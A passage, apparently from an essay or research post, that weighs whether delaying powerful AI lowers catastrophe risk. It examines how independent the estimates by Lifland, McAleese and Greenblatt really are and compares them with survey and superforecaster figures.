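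People who wanted to minimise the chance of catastrophe, and faced a 0.1 percent risk each year from other dangers, would wait about 210 years, until the risk from AI had fallen to 11 percent. That figure extrapolates Lifland's rough guess over two centuries, which is too far for a serious forecast. But it shows that two people can agree about how much safer AI gets each year and still disagree completely about whether to wait.

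The estimates are also less independent than they look. Lifland, McAleese and Greenblatt made separate guesses, but all three write about AI risk for much the same community and draw on many of the same arguments. Six of the people Forethought thanks for comments on its comparison also commented on Bostrom's paper. Davidson, who works at Forethought, commented on Bostrom's paper too, and Lifland and colleagues used his simple model of takeoff in their November forecast. Agreement among these people that later is probably safer is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of unconnected people.

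The AI Impacts surveys draw on a much wider group, but their questions do not cover the risk given arrival at different dates. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration are the most clearly independent, since most were superforecasters with no stake in the field. Their median answers imply a risk of extinction or near-total collapse of about 0.13 percent if powerful AI arrives this century. If they are right, no delay could lower that risk by more than about 0.13 percentage points.
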